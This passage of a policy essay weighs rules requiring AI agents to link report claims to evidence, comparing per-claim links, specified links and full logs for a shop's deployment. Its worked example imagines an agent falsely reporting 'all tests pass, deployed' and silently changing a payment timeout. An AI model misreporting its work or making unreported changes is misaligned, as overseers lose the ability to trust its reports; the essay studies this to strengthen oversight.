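The most serious objection is that links create false assurance. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised people's trust even when they were broken or invented. Farley worries that signatures can mislead people in a similar way. If a receipt supplies the key for checking its own signature, a forger can make up both, and the check will pass. Farley considers this "strictly worse than no signature at all". Under Farley's draft, software that shows evidence to people must distinguish evidence with a verified, independent signature from evidence that the signer merely asserts.

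In work reports, a link that nobody has checked should look different from one that a checker has opened and accepted. Some readers would ignore the difference, so this would reduce the problem but not remove it. If nobody will check the links, it is probably better not to require them.

The time and money required are a weaker objection. Recording a link takes milliseconds and a machine check costs cents, so the main demand is on people's time. Linking every claim needn't take much of that time if software checks the links and people read only the important or doubtful cases.

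A requirement could also make reports shorter or vaguer, because an agent that makes fewer claims has fewer links to provide. It might leave out the most useful statements. For example, "I have not tried pressing 'pay' twice with the live provider" is a valuable warning, but there's no obvious log entry to link to. A strict requirement could easily make reports worse unless it also let the agent mark statements as unverified and separately listed what every report has to cover.

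Linking evidence can also expose secrets. Birkholz and colleagues note that tool results can contain personal data and that a model's reasoning can contain confidential information. The shop's logs might include customers' addresses or the password to its payment system, and a link makes these easier to find. Farley's draft forbids receipts from containing raw prompts, tool arguments or passwords for other software. However, it allows a preview of the first 256 characters of a tool's input or output, which is long enough to include a card number.

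Leaving out the details is only a partial solution, because whether a claim is true often depends on them. Zhao points out that AIMS's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not settings such as an email's recipient. For the shop, a receipt that records "ran tests" without the version number can't support a claim about version 42.

Farley's draft describes a way to reveal one field of a receipt and hide the rest. The software that issues the receipt hashes each field together with its name and a random value called a salt. It then combines these hashes into a single hash and signs it. Later, the shop can reveal the version number and its salt, plus a few of the other hashes, and an auditor can confirm that the number was in the signed receipt. Without the salt, an outsider could work out a hidden version number by hashing "41", "42" and "43" and seeing which one matched.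 The auditor still can't tell whether a hidden field would change their conclusion, so for serious disputes someone trustworthy needs access to the full record.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a rule about claims doesn't cover an action that the agent never mentions, such as deleting a test. Finding the deletion requires a complete log and a person or program to search it.

### Could independent checkers replace the links?

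Checkers such as SAURON and FaithDetector work without the agent's links. Some tests of the outcome, such as querying each server for the version it is running, don't use the report. Someone could reasonably conclude that developers should build better logs and checkers and ignore the evidence an agent chooses.

Much of this is right. An organisation that could have only a log or links should choose the log, because a checker can work from a good log without links, but links are of little use without a trustworthy record behind them.

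Links still show something a log doesn't, which is what the agent took to be proof. If an agent links "deployed and healthy" to a health check of an older version, the engineer learns that the claim is unsupported and how the mistake happened. A checker that searches independently might find better evidence and never notice the agent's misunderstanding, which could then affect the next task. Links also help a person who disagrees with the checker look at the evidence directly.

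Outcome tests cover only the outcomes somebody thought to test. They also can't verify an explanation, such as the claim that a slow network caused the double charge, so the agent still has to show the evidence that led it to that explanation.

### Three possible rules for the shop

Suppose the shop's agent again reports, "Fixed the bug, all tests pass, deployed." In fact, the double-payment test passes on version 42, but only with the simulated payment provider. Three of the 312 tests didn't run, and two of the four servers still have version 41. The agent also shortened how long the shop waits for the payment provider to respond, without reporting it.

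One possible rule requires a link for every claim and lets the agent choose it. Another requires links only for the claims on which a decision depends. In such a short report, both rules cover the same three claims. But under the second rule, the engineer can name a few important claims in advance and specify the evidence for each. She might ask for the double-payment test on both versions, the full test output with the number of tests skipped, and the version number from each server. She couldn't do this for all 40 claims in a longer report.

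A third option is to require no links but keep a full log. The harness, the test server and the shop's servers would write the log, and the agent couldn't change it.

| What is wrong | Link for every claim | Specified links for decisive claims | Full log without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests didn't run | Found if someone reads the linked output | Found, because the evidence must include the number skipped | Found if a checker compares the log with the report |
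| Two servers have the old version | Missed if the agent links to a success message | Found, because each server must give its version | Found if a checker looks at the servers' logs |
| Nobody tried the live payment provider | Probably missed | Found only if the engineer asked for this test | Found if a checker asks which provider the tests used |
| The agent changed the waiting time and didn't mention it | Missed | Missed | Recorded, and found if someone searches for unreported changes |

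If the agent had never run any tests, all three rules could expose this, though the two that require links would do so more easily.

The claim "deployed" shows why it matters who chooses the evidence. An agent free to pick any link could use the release command's success message, or a receipt like the one in Farley's worked example, which records the decision "allow" for a tool called "deploy". That receipt shows only that the agent had permission to release the software. As Farley warns, it isn't evidence that the release took place, let alone that it reached all four servers.

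The shortened waiting time appears only in the log, where it may be one line among hundreds. The shop would probably do best with both a full log and specified links for the decisive claims. Software could then search the log for changes missing from the report.

### When each rule makes sense, and who would enforce it

Requiring a link for every claim is reasonable when readers may rely on any sentence, as in a research report that other people will quote, and when a machine checks every link. The agent also needs a way to mark statements as unverified. The harness can enforce part of this rule by sending any report with missing or broken links back to the agent. The developer or the customer also has to run a checker to judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

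Requiring links for decisive claims suits work that leads to a decision someone can describe in advance, such as releasing software, making a payment or deleting data. The team responsible for the decision has to choose which claims need links and what evidence each one requires. It can then build the rule into its own systems. For example, the shop's release system could block version 42 from being marked as live until all four servers report that they are running it, regardless of what the agent writes.

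Some companies favour a similar approach to human approval. The Technology Policy Institute lists ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta among those that told NIST that human oversight should depend on the stakes. Docusign's example was a $1 million renewal that went through without a checkpoint.

A full log without links is reasonable for frequent, low-stakes work that is easy to undo, if a good checker searches the log and someone acts on what it finds. The team that runs the systems must make sure the agent can't bypass or edit the log. This is harder when the agent's vendor also runs the harness and keeps the records. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. Buyers could put the answers in the contract, along with how long the vendor must keep the records.

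Regulators could enforce logging for high-risk systems. The European Union's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and keep relevant data. It can also appoint outside auditors and fine companies that give it misleading information. But it couldn't use Article 12 to penalise a developer merely for leaving an agent's claims unlinked, because the article doesn't require links.

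In the United States, trade associations have asked NIST for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular methods, so a federal requirement for linked claims seems unlikely soon. For now, customers and engineering teams would have to enforce their own requirement by rejecting important work that lacks the evidence they asked for.
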